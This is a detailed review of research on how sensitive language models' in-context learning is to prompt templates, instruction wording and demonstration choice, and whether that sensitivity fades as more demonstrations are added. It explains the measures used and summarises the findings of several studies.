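# Prompt sensitivity in in-context learning: does it persist as demonstrations are added?

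## What prompt sensitivity is and what it would mean for it to persist

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's answers, or in its accuracy, when the prompt changes but the task does not. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text a person gives it to continue. Many prompts contain a few solved examples of the task. The model learns the task from those examples and performs it on a new case, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers call this in-context learning.

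In-context learning works well, but small changes to the prompt can disrupt it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in details like spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points for a single model. The obvious hope is that adding examples will fix this, since after fifty solved cases it should hardly matter whether a colon follows the word "Review". Researchers disagree about whether it does, in good part because they vary different things, measure the effects differently and mean different things by "persist".

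### A prompt and its parts

Here is a short prompt for sorting restaurant reviews:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: The soup was cold and nobody came to our table.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Best noodles in town, and cheap too.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would happily eat here every week.
Sentiment:
```

The opening sentence is the instruction, which describes the task. The two solved reviews are demonstrations, or "shots". N is the number of demonstrations, so this is a two-shot prompt with N = 2. The unsolved review at the end is the query, and whatever the model writes after the last "Sentiment:" counts as its answer. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands.

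The template is the layout that turns each raw example into text. In this prompt it consists of the field names "Review" and "Sentiment", the colons, the line breaks, the capital letters and the label words "positive" and "negative". In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) divided a template into four components: a pattern for the input, a pattern for the label, a string between the two, and a string between demonstrations. They combined a handful of ordinary options for each component, which gave 216 templates for one sentiment data set.

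### Four things that studies vary

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, write the model's predicted label as f(x, I, S, σ), where x is the query, I the instruction, S the set of demonstrations and σ their order. With a template T added, this notation covers nearly everything that studies of prompt sensitivity vary. Writing "REVIEW -" instead of "Review:" changes T, and asking "Did the customer like the restaurant?" changes I. Using two other reviews changes S. Putting the noodle review before the soup review changes σ, and the effect of that change on accuracy is order sensitivity.

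Evidence about one of these does not automatically carry over to another. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) tried 20 templates and 20 paraphrases of each question on the same models. Their index takes the answer a model gave to one version of a prompt and measures how much the log-probability of that answer shifts, per token, under another version. A score of zero means the version made no difference. With no demonstrations in the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 1.12 for template changes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, but only 0.16 for paraphrases. On Alpaca, a collection of open-ended requests, its score was higher for paraphrases (0.25) than for templates (0.20). Testing only paraphrases of MMLU questions would have made Llama-2-7B look fairly steady.

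Another reason to keep the four apart is that their effects on the prompt change differently as N grows. A new instruction replaces one sentence, which becomes a smaller share of the prompt with each added demonstration, while a new template rewrites every demonstration, so the change grows with the prompt. The number of possible orders rises from 2 for two demonstrations to 24 for four and about 3 × 10^64 for fifty, at which point nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. *When Context Sticks* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that order can sometimes matter more than the choice of examples.

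Only some experiments isolate one factor. Sclar and colleagues held the choice and order of demonstrations fixed for each task and each N, so their results measure only the effect of the template. Voronov and colleagues report standard deviations over 30 runs (ten templates for each of three sets of demonstrations), so their figures combine the effects of the template and the demonstrations.

It is also hard to decide when two prompts pose the same task. Sclar and colleagues define this strictly. In their grammar of formats, two templates are equivalent only if they share the same field names and structure, though separators, spacing, casing and the numbering of options can vary. Voronov and colleagues also vary the field names and the phrase around the label, for instance changing "sentiment: {}" to "All in all {}.". Chen and colleagues allow the most variation of the three, using instructions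 that different people had written for the same data set, such as "Is this product review positive?" and "Based on this review, would the user recommend this product?" Replacing one such instruction with another changed the label GPT-J-6B predicted 43% of the time, after a correction for the model's bias towards particular labels. Some of these changes are surely reasonable, since a customer can like a product and still not recommend it.

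*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) uses "sensitivity" in a sense that falls outside the definition. It measures "label-demonstration sensitivity", the effect of getting the labels in the demonstrations right or wrong, and finds that it rises as the number of examples goes from 1 to 16. This is roughly what one should want, because a model that learns more from its examples will also suffer more from incorrectly labeled ones. Without the definition, a reader could easily mistake this rise for proof that demonstrations make prompt sensitivity worse.

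### How to measure it

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy when the same test items are run through a set of equivalent templates. It shows how much accuracy one could lose by picking the wrong template. The spread also depends on how many templates one tries, because adding a template can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 sampled templates to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

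The standard deviation of accuracy across templates takes every result into account, not only the highest and lowest. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses it, and Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, prefer it to the spread because a single outlier template can inflate the spread.

Both measures average over items before comparing templates, so they can miss changes in individual answers. Those changes matter when an item is someone's loan application or medical note. Suppose a model is tested on 100 reviews with two templates. It is right only on reviews 1 to 80 with template A, and only on reviews 21 to 100 with template B. Accuracy is 80% with both, so the spread and standard deviation are zero. Yet the model's answers differ on reviews 1 to 20 and 81 to 100, which is 40 of the 100 reviews.

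This shows up in disagreement, which for a pair of templates is the share of items on which the model's outputs differ. In the example, it is 40%. Researchers measure disagreement in several ways. Chen and colleagues measure the share of altered prompts that change the predicted label. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the opposite, output consistency, which is the share of items that get identical predictions across templates. Hejabi and colleagues report agreement, the chance that two templates drawn at random give the same label for the same item.

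The two kinds of measure can give very different results on real data. On the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, Hejabi and colleagues found that the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across templates. But agreement was 50.9%, meaning that two random templates gave the same answer about half the time. WiC, a test of word meanings, showed the reverse, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points and agreement of 85%. Mean F1 on WiC was just 11, probably because the model gave nearly every item the same label, so a few changed answers moved the score a long way.

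In the thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) relates the two views with a formula that compares the gap between the best and worst template for each item, averaged over items, with the gap for the whole data set. The whole-data-set gap can never exceed the average per-item gap, because no single template can beat choosing the best template for each item. In four fine-tuned models on 11 data sets, the whole-data-set gap was on average 54% smaller than the per-item gap. HellaSwag was the exception, at about 15%, because a few templates did badly on all its items. This appears to conflict with the result from Hejabi and colleagues on the same benchmark. The two studies used different models and scoring rules, so how much templates and items interact apparently depends on more than the data set.

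Measures of disagreement differ in how they treat wrong answers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) averages the difference in correctness over all pairs of prompts for a question. If a model answers "Paris" under one template and "Rome" under another, and the right answer is "Madrid", the difference in correctness is zero. Chatterjee and colleagues object to accuracy-based measures for this reason. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid the problem by ignoring correctness. They collect the predicted labels over 30 rephrasings and compute their entropy, scaled so that 0 means the same label every time and 1 means all labels equally often. This method also works without an answer key.

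Measuring agreement without correctness can mislead, though. A broken model that always outputs "positive" has perfect agreement, and a model that samples its answers at random will give different answers even when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, therefore compares a model's agreement across two wordings with its agreement across repeats of the same wording, and counts only the difference as sensitivity to the wording.

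### When the spread shrinks for the wrong reason

Adding demonstrations usually raises accuracy, which can shrink the spread on its own because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Suppose that switching from template A to template B multiplies the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by 8/3, whatever the value of N. If A gets 60% right with two demonstrations (odds of 1.5), B gets 80% (odds of 4), a spread of 20 points. If A gets 96% right with fifty demonstrations (odds of 24), B gets about 98.5% (odds of 64), a spread of about 2.5 points.

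This example keeps the template's effect on the odds of a correct answer constant. A now produces 2.6 times as many mistakes as B, up from twice as many. The spread fell by seven-eighths only because accuracy with both templates is now close to 100%.

High accuracy also limits how much templates can disagree. Two templates with error rates of 4% and 1.5% can differ on at most 5.5% of the items. Partly for this reason, Sadrieh avoided using one popular scoring rule as the main measure. Accuracy under that rule quickly approached the ceiling, which shrank the differences between the methods the thesis compared. Low accuracy causes a similar problem. An item that the model gets wrong under every template shows no variation in correctness, so a very inaccurate model can look robust. If demonstrations then make the model more accurate, its measured sensitivity may increase.

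A decline in the spread between templates matters to someone who just wants correct labels, even if it happens because accuracy is near 100%. Choosing the worse template used to produce 20 more wrong answers in every hundred and now produces two or three more. But such a decline doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on the layout. A study that reports the spread at each N should report the accuracy beside it and ideally include tasks hard enough that accuracy stays well short of 100%.

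### Three meanings of "persist"

Suppose a paper concludes that prompt sensitivity persists as demonstrations accumulate. That could mean any of the following:

- Sensitivity is still above zero at the largest N tested.
- Sensitivity does not shrink as N grows.
- Sensitivity would not vanish however large N became.

These can easily differ for the same data. If the spread is 20, 10 and 5 points at N = 1, 4 and 16, sensitivity is shrinking but still above zero, and we can't tell whether it would ever vanish. If the spread keeps halving each time N quadruples, it will be down to one point at N = 400 and will keep falling. But a curve that levels off at 3 points also passes within a point of all three measurements.

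The claim that sensitivity remains above zero is weak, because some of any measured spread is noise. If ten templates all had a true accuracy of 80% and made errors independently, the best would still beat the worst by about 12 points on average in a test of 100 items, and by about 4 points in a test of 1,000. So a nonzero spread at the largest N is weak evidence of sensitivity until someone compares it with the spread expected from noise. Sclar and colleagues make this claim when they write that extra examples do not eliminate the spread. Chatterjee and colleagues report that a single demonstration usually cuts sensitivity sharply and that a second and third change little. Both findings can be true, since sensitivity can drop sharply and then level off above zero.

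Showing that sensitivity does not shrink requires measuring it at several numbers of demonstrations, with the same templates and items each time, and checking for ceiling effects. Even then, the finding covers only the range tested. If sensitivity stays constant from one to five demonstrations, it could still change by five hundred.

No experiment can establish that sensitivity would never vanish, because every experiment stops at a finite number of demonstrations. That claim needs a theory of how the model uses its examples. In Bayesian accounts, which treat the model as inferring a hidden task from the prompt, good examples eventually outweigh a misleading instruction. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) derives conditions under which this fails. Sensitivity fades if all the demonstrations carry the same wrong instruction, but persists if each carries a different one. *Out of Support,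 Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests the same contrast on a large pretrained model, using 1 to 50 demonstrations of three-digit addition with a wrong symbol in place of the plus sign, and finds a pattern consistent with this. Because the test stops at 50 demonstrations, the claim that sensitivity never vanishes still depends mostly on the theorems and their assumptions.

### Why the answer matters

Benchmarks often compare models on a single template, which is reliable only if the choice of template hardly affects which model scores higher. Sclar and colleagues tested this with one and five demonstrations. When either of two Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters) led by at least 2 points under one template, the other led by at least 2 points under a different template about 14% of the time. Choosing one good template for all models doesn't solve the problem, because Voronov and colleagues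 found that the best templates for one model often do poorly on another, even within the same family. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) question single-prompt evaluation and offer a large data set of model predictions under many prompt variations. If a few more demonstrations made the ranking stable, evaluators could keep using one template; otherwise, they have to run many and report a range. *Flaw or Artifact?* measures how stable the ranking is across templates by ordering the models under each one and computing how well the orderings correlate.

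Someone building an application can use sensitivity to decide whether to keep working on a prompt, as Errica and colleagues suggest. If a model's predictions change a lot with the phrasing, rewriting the prompt may help, and if they barely change, there may be little left to gain. If adding five demonstrations makes the exact wording of the instruction irrelevant, labelling five examples is a better use of time than rewording it. If the instruction stops mattering but the template matters as much as before, the time should go into testing separators and field names. Labelling examples and writing instructions may also partly replace each other, because *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* finds that a more detailed task description weakens the influence of the labels in the demonstrations.

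## Experiments that change the template with one to five demonstrations

Much of the evidence that extra examples don't eliminate template sensitivity comes from Sclar and colleagues, who built a tool called FormatSpread to measure it. They report that sensitivity remains when the number of few-shot examples increases from one to five. They worked mainly with Llama 2 and Falcon models, which are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's models do. But their main experiment is a good place to start because it changes only the template.

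### FormatSpread: one example against five

FormatSpread generates templates from a small grammar. Each field in a template has a name such as "Review", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins the fields with a string such as a line break or two vertical bars. For multiple-choice tasks it can also number the options in different styles, such as (A), ii. or [3]. These three layouts, for example, count as equivalent:

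```
Review: The soup was cold.
Sentiment: negative

REVIEW - The soup was cold., SENTIMENT - negative

review:: The soup was cold. || sentiment:: negative
```

Further rules keep the layouts natural. Separators that match in the original template must change together. If the options are renumbered from A and B to I and II, any mention of "A or B" in the instruction changes too.

Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Nineteen tasks were multiple-choice and 34 were classification. They drew one random set of examples for each task and each N, and sampled ten templates per task. They counted the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

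The median spread over all the models and both values of N was 7.5 accuracy points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model. With ten templates and 1,000 test items, noise alone could produce a spread of up to 4 or 5 points, so the template may have mattered very little on the less sensitive half of the tasks.

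Prompt layout greatly affected accuracy on the most sensitive tasks. One task asks the model to choose which of four types of stereotype a short passage contains. Llama-2-7B got 4.3% right with the layout "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. Scoring the same two layouts by whether the generated text began with the right answer reversed the ranking, with 61.2% for the version with colons and 33.2% for the version without.

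Ten templates can easily miss the best and the worst, so Sclar and colleagues also searched a pool of 320. Running all of them on 1,000 items would take 320,000 model calls per task. They treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. Their method, Thompson sampling, works like this:

1. Keep a probability distribution over the accuracy of each template, starting from a guess based on the original template's score.
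2. Draw a random value from each distribution, and run a small batch of new test items on the template with the highest draw.
3. Update that template's distribution with the results, and repeat until half the budget is gone.
4. Spend the other half in the same way, looking for the lowest accuracy.

The method soon stops using calls on mediocre templates, which leaves more for the best and worst ones. With 51,200 calls, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the calls equally among templates came within 4.

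The researchers used this search to compare one example with five on Llama-2-70B, with a budget of 40,000 calls per task. With one example, a quarter of tasks had a spread of at least 0.292, or about 29 points. With five examples, that threshold was 0.310. The largest spread on any task went from 0.876 to 0.841. There is no sign that four more examples made the model steadier, at least on the most sensitive tasks. However, the comparison uses only one draw of examples for each N, so part of any difference could come from which examples were in the prompt.

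GPT-3.5 had a smaller median spread over the 320 templates, at 6.4 points compared with 17.1 for Llama-2-70B with one example. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers could not see GPT-3.5's full probabilities and had to score the text it generated. GPT-3.5's spread still reached 56 points on at least one task.

Sclar and colleagues measured how often the generated text matched any valid option, right or wrong. Across tasks and templates, this share correlated with accuracy at 0.70 for Llama-2-7B with one example and 0.76 with five. For Falcon-7B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93. Templates that lowered accuracy therefore tended to be those where the model more often failed to give a valid answer. This link was about as strong with five examples as with one, even though examples show the model what an answer looks like. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly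 reports that, for four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, differences in accuracy between layouts depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the output.

### Small changes with unpredictable effects

If small changes to a template had smooth effects, people could improve a template step by step and perhaps learn which features to avoid. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three templates, each differing from the one before by a single change. They sampled 300 chains for each of 24 tasks. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the rest. Both figures are close to the 33.3% expected if the three accuracies were in random order, since two of the six possible orders rise or fall steadily. If each change had its own independent effect, equally likely to help or hurt, the figure would be about 50%.

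Noise could also make accuracy look this irregular across templates. Each accuracy comes from 250 items, so its standard error is up to 3 points. In a separate test with the same scoring rule, about three-quarters of single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points. Many of the chains must therefore have compared templates whose accuracies were too close to distinguish reliably, and such chains would also be monotonic a third of the time by chance. Either way, tuning a template one change at a time won't work with samples of this size.

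Few features predicted accuracy on their own. The researchers tested 500 templates on each of 31 tasks and looked for pairs of options whose accuracy distributions barely overlapped. They found such pairs on 22% of tasks for the separators that follow field names, and on 10% for numbering styles. They found none for capitalization, although changing only the capitals in a particular template sometimes shifted accuracy by 10 points.

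The template also affects the model's internal representation of the prompt. Just before Llama-2-7B produces the first word of its answer, its last layer represents the whole prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from these numbers which of ten templates the prompt had used, for prompts with one example and with five. After compressing each list to its 100 main directions of variation, they could identify the template at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks. Continuing in the same style requires some record of the layout, so this isn't a defect in itself. But the spread tended to be larger on tasks where two directions were enough to tell the templates apart. The correlation was 0.42, and 0.56 in the five-example setting, so the connection between the layout and the answer remained with five examples in the prompt.

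### Two and four examples, with freer templates

Voronov and colleagues allowed more varied templates and tested many more models, 21 from eight families. They used four standard classification data sets, covering film reviews, news topics, encyclopedia topics and types of question. Accuracy generally rose between two and four examples, but it varied so much that the rise was hard to see. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation reached 35% of the mean. A model with a mean accuracy of 60% could thus have a standard deviation of 21 points.

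These figures mix the choice of template with the choice of demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation the templates caused. Suppose the templates alone would produce a standard deviation of 12 points, and the choice of demonstrations 9. If the two effects are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(12² + 9²) = 15 points. If adding demonstrations makes their selection matter less, so that its effect drops from 9 points to 5, the combined figure falls to 13, although the templates matter as much as before. A change in these deviations between two and four examples could therefore come from either source.

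Voronov and colleagues isolate the template's effect better when they test whether good templates carry over from one setting to another. They ranked 30 templates in each setting and took the top ten. For each pair of settings, they then divided the number of templates in both lists by the number in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists drawn at random would score about 0.2. With two examples, held fixed for all models, only a few pairs of models scored above 0.5, which requires at least seven shared templates. Changing how the model's prediction is computed was just as disruptive. Average scores for pairs of prediction methods ranged from 0.23, barely above chance, to 0.54.

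Sclar and colleagues found the same lack of agreement between models. When one template beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also did so on Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

On the AG News data set, adding demonstrations changed which templates performed best, even when the researchers chose the extra ones by the same method. So someone who finds a good template with two examples can't count on it with four. The spread between templates could also be the same at N = 2 and N = 4 even though their ranking had changed. A shrinking spread would be easier to interpret if the same templates remained the worst, but by a smaller margin. Part of the change in ranking may again come from the particular examples, since a longer prompt contains different ones.

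More elaborate methods didn't remove the sensitivity to the template. Calibration, which corrects the model's bias towards certain labels, gave the highest average accuracy more often than the alternatives. But it remained more sensitive to the template than "channel" prediction, which scores each label by how probable the input text is given that label. With four examples, one method for choosing better demonstrations raised average accuracy in most cases, but the deviations stayed very high. Another method produced steadier but worse results.

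What did help was using several templates at once. Voronov and colleagues ran each query through five templates and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each label. Here are the results for film reviews with two demonstrations, as mean accuracy with the standard deviation in points:

| Model | One template | Five templates |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% ± 17 | 74% ± 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 77% ± 16 | 81% ± 0 |
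| Falcon 40B | 79% ± 17 | 93% ± 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 79% ± 17 | 85% ± 9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% ± 14 | 95% ± 1 |

The deviations for the ensembles come from only five runs, so a figure of 0 or 1 probably understates the true variation. Still, the gains are large, and they require no extra labelled examples, only five model calls instead of one. They also suggest that the model could already do the task. Each template caused errors on different reviews, and averaging across templates removed many of them.

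### The character between the examples

A template also includes the separator between demonstrations. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only this separator, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols, including the line break. They tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, all newer than the models in the earlier experiments, and used the customary number of demonstrations for each benchmark.

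On the exam benchmark MMLU, the spread was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for the 70-billion-parameter version, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o had the largest spread, at 46 points, but two characters account for most of it. It scored 33% with question marks between the examples and 49% with colons, compared with 61% to 79% with the other 28 characters. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gemma's 16-point spread came entirely from the question mark, and its scores with the other 29 characters fell within 2.4 points of each other. Perhaps a question mark between examples looks like part of the next question. Qwen's MMLU scores were spread throughout the range from 40% to 65%, so a few unusual characters don't explain its sensitivity.

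In Su and colleagues' MMLU tables, when the three smaller models all use the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma with the other five. Llama-3.1-8B never leads, so it could come first only if the models used different characters. These results support a weaker claim than Su and colleagues' statement that changing the character can put any model in the lead.

To see whether more demonstrations help, they compared a space with a line break on two classification tasks, using two to ten demonstrations. They replaced the class names with codes such as "class_00" so the models had to learn the classes from the demonstrations. The choice of character made a large difference across this range. On Banking77, which sorts customer questions to a bank into 77 categories, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the character.

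The 80% result is hard to explain if "ten demonstrations" means ten in total, because ten examples could show at most ten of the 77 codes and the model would have no way to know the rest. More likely, either the count is per class, which would mean up to 770 examples in a prompt, or the test used only some of the classes. If the count is per class, the prompts were much longer than ten examples, and the result is stronger evidence that sensitivity can persist with many examples. But the test compared only two characters, and one of them, the space, barely marks where an example ends.

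To look for the cause, the researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B look up a key in a list and return the matching value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator character. They then measured how strongly the answer depended on the right key compared with the other keys, and this score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt. The result fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the separator helped in some other way, because any model that finds the right answer will depend more on the right key.

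As one of two remedies, Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on data with randomly varied separators. This brought no consistent improvement, but there was little to improve, because after ordinary fine-tuning the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 to 2 points across the 30 characters on all three benchmarks. Without scores from before the fine-tuning, we can't tell whether it removed the sensitivity or the model never had much.

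The other remedy was to add a line to the prompt saying which character separates the examples. This raised average accuracy for every model they tried it on, by as much as 28 points, and they describe it as a boost to robustness. The spreads in their tables are less encouraging. Here they are in points, before and after adding the line:

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
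| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 → 17.5 | 5.8 → 6.4 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 → 16.5 | 2.6 → 1.7 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 → 15.7 | 1.8 → 6.2 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

The spread fell in five cases and rose in four. Telling the model about the separator is easy and probably worth doing, but it mostly improves accuracy and only sometimes reduces sensitivity.

### The first example may matter most

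None of these experiments measures how the spread changes between no examples and one. Other work suggests that most of the improvement comes with the first example.

Habba and colleagues tested five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with zero and with five examples. They combined 6 ways of numbering the options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options and 13 phrasings of the instruction into 3,276 prompts for each question with each number of examples. Accuracy consistently varied less with five examples than with none across data sets, although the improvement was minimal on some, such as Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. Even with five examples, the gap between the best and worst prompts stayed above 20 points on the data sets they plotted.

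That last 20-point range, taken over thousands of prompts, is weak evidence of remaining sensitivity, even though real prompts share many of their errors, which reduces the effect of chance. Each accuracy was computed from 100 questions. If 3,276 prompts all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best would beat the worst by more than 25 points by chance alone. The decline from zero to five examples is more convincing, because both settings use the same number of prompts and questions.

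The most direct recent test is *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which varies both the template and the number of examples, from zero to three, on open models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. Its five templates differ only in details like capitals and separators. The method splits the model's confidence in the right answer into contributions from single words and combinations of words in the question and options, then measures how much those contributions change under a new template. Adding examples reduced sensitivity in every model tested. For most models, the first example reduced it the most, and later examples reduced it more slowly. The measure can't be converted into accuracy points, because most of the important contributions changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same.

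This fits the earlier finding by Chatterjee and colleagues that one demonstration cuts sensitivity sharply and the next two change little. It also removes much of the apparent conflict with Sclar and colleagues. If most of the reduction comes from the first demonstration, an experiment that starts at one demonstration will miss most of the improvement that an experiment starting at zero would find. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the studies use different models and measures.

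Other studies from 2026 tend to vary either the number of examples or the format, but not both. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) changes the number of examples but formats every article and category the same way. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) changes the format but not the number of examples. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models on facts about an invented universe, presented as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy fell and the format began to matter. For one model, the gap between formats reached 48 points at 128,000 tokens.

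Eliav's results show that a model can seem insensitive to format on easy material but be very sensitive to it on hard material. If someone repeated the FormatSpread experiment on a current model with the 2023 tasks, a small spread might only mean that the tasks had become too easy. Eliav's results don't show that newer models are sensitive to the template of their demonstrations, because recalling facts from a reference text is different from learning a task from examples.

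### What five examples can and cannot settle

In the 2023 results, sensitivity was still well above zero with five examples, so it clearly persisted in the weakest sense of the word. Llama-2-70B had a spread of 31 points or more on a quarter of the tasks. Chance would account for about 9 points at most, even with 320 templates to choose from.

The Llama-2-70B results at one and five examples rule out a rapid decline in sensitivity on the most sensitive tasks, but not a slow one. If the spread had fallen in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, it would have dropped from 0.292 to 0.13, but it was 0.310. If each added example cut the spread by only 3%, it would still be 0.26 at five examples, and the random choice of examples could easily hide a change that small. At a hundred examples, the same rate of decline would bring the spread below 0.015, which hardly anyone would care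 about. Results at one and five examples alone can't distinguish this slow decline from no change.

Results with one to five demonstrations don't really support the claim that sensitivity would never vanish. The most helpful experiment would be a simple one that tests a current model on tasks that are still hard for it, keeps the same templates throughout, and raises the number of demonstrations from zero to several hundred, with several draws of demonstrations at each step. That would show whether sensitivity levels off after the first demonstration or falls too slowly for five demonstrations to reveal the decline.

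## Experiments that reword the instruction while examples are added

Rewording the instruction doesn't change the demonstrations, so its effect should shrink as examples are added. Experiments mostly support this. An early one, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), tested an instruction-tuned model, which has extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. Adding up to 16 examples lowered the standard deviation across instruction templates in every group of tasks. But the experiment only compared prompts with and without examples, so it doesn't show whether one example would have done as well as 16. Later experiments add examples in smaller steps, up to a maximum of seven.

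### POSIX: how far the probability of an answer shifts

Chatterjee and colleagues reworded the question and left the rest of the prompt alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 20 paraphrases of each MMLU question, which makes 21 versions with the original. For each question, their index is:

```
ψ = 1/(K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |
```

K is the number of versions, xⱼ is one of them, and yⱼ is the model's answer to it. P(yⱼ | xⱼ) is the probability of that answer under its own prompt, and P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is its probability under another version. If the wording makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The absolute value keeps increases and decreases in probability from cancelling out. Lⱼ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and dividing by it makes long and short answers comparable. Dividing the double sum by K(K − 1) gives the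 average over all pairs of versions. POSIX is the mean of ψ over all questions.

Suppose a model answers "positive" to prompt A with probability 0.8 and "negative" to prompt B with probability 0.6. "Positive" then has probability 0.4 under B, and "negative" has probability 0.2 under A. The two terms are log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 and log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, and ψ is their average, about 0.90. If the model instead answers "positive" to both prompts, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, ψ is 0.25, so ψ can be above zero when only the model's confidence changes.

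Here are the MMLU scores with zero to three examples, for two base models and their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | What changes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | question wording | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | question wording | 0.135 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.068 |
| Mistral-7B | question wording | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | question wording | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
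| Llama-2-7B | template | 1.120 | 0.513 | 0.482 | 0.554 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | template | 0.809 | 0.357 | 0.272 | 0.249 |
| Mistral-7B | template | 1.222 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.230 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | template | 1.464 | 1.387 | 1.128 | 1.101 |

The first example cut sensitivity to the question's wording by 78% in Llama-2-7B and by 33% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the other two models in between. The second and third examples did not reduce it further. All four models scored very slightly higher with three examples than with one.

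Some of the initial drop may come from the tokens generated after the answer. An MMLU answer is a single letter, but the models generated five tokens per question. Without an example, a model has little indication of what should follow the letter. One solved question provides a pattern, which makes the other four tokens more predictable under every wording. This lowers the index even if the choice of letter is no steadier.

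### ProSA: right under one prompt, wrong under another

A measure based on correct answers avoids that problem. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 prompts for each data set: three plain requests, three that gave the model a role, three with emotional encouragement and three with requirements for the output. Their PromptSensiScore is the share of prompt pairs in which the model is right with one prompt and wrong with the other, averaged over all questions.

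With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs. If a model gets a question right under 11 prompts and wrong under one, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, for a score of 0.17. An even split gives the maximum score of 0.55, with 36 pairs disagreeing. The researchers generally call a model highly robust if its average score is below 0.1. This threshold is easy to meet on an easy test, since a model with 95% average accuracy can't score above 0.10.

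The experiments covered eight open models and four data sets: CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming). On every data set except MATH, the more accurate models tended to be less sensitive, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

The experiment that adds examples is smaller, covering four Qwen1.5 chat models (7 to 110 billion parameters) on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge with zero, one, three, five and seven examples. Each longer prompt kept the examples of the shorter one to minimize changes in the choice of examples. Sensitivity fell in every model, with the largest drop between zero and one example. On ARC-Challenge it fell noticeably even though accuracy hardly improved, so a ceiling effect on accuracy can't fully explain the drop there.

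All four models scored similarly on CommonsenseQA without examples, but the larger ones improved more as examples were added. Zhuo and colleagues did not have the computing power to test a dozen or more examples, so they leave open whether the smaller models would catch up if given that many.

Prompts with output requirements also differ from plain requests in more than wording, because they give the model extra information. A single solved example can supply much of the same information, which could explain why one example has such a large effect.

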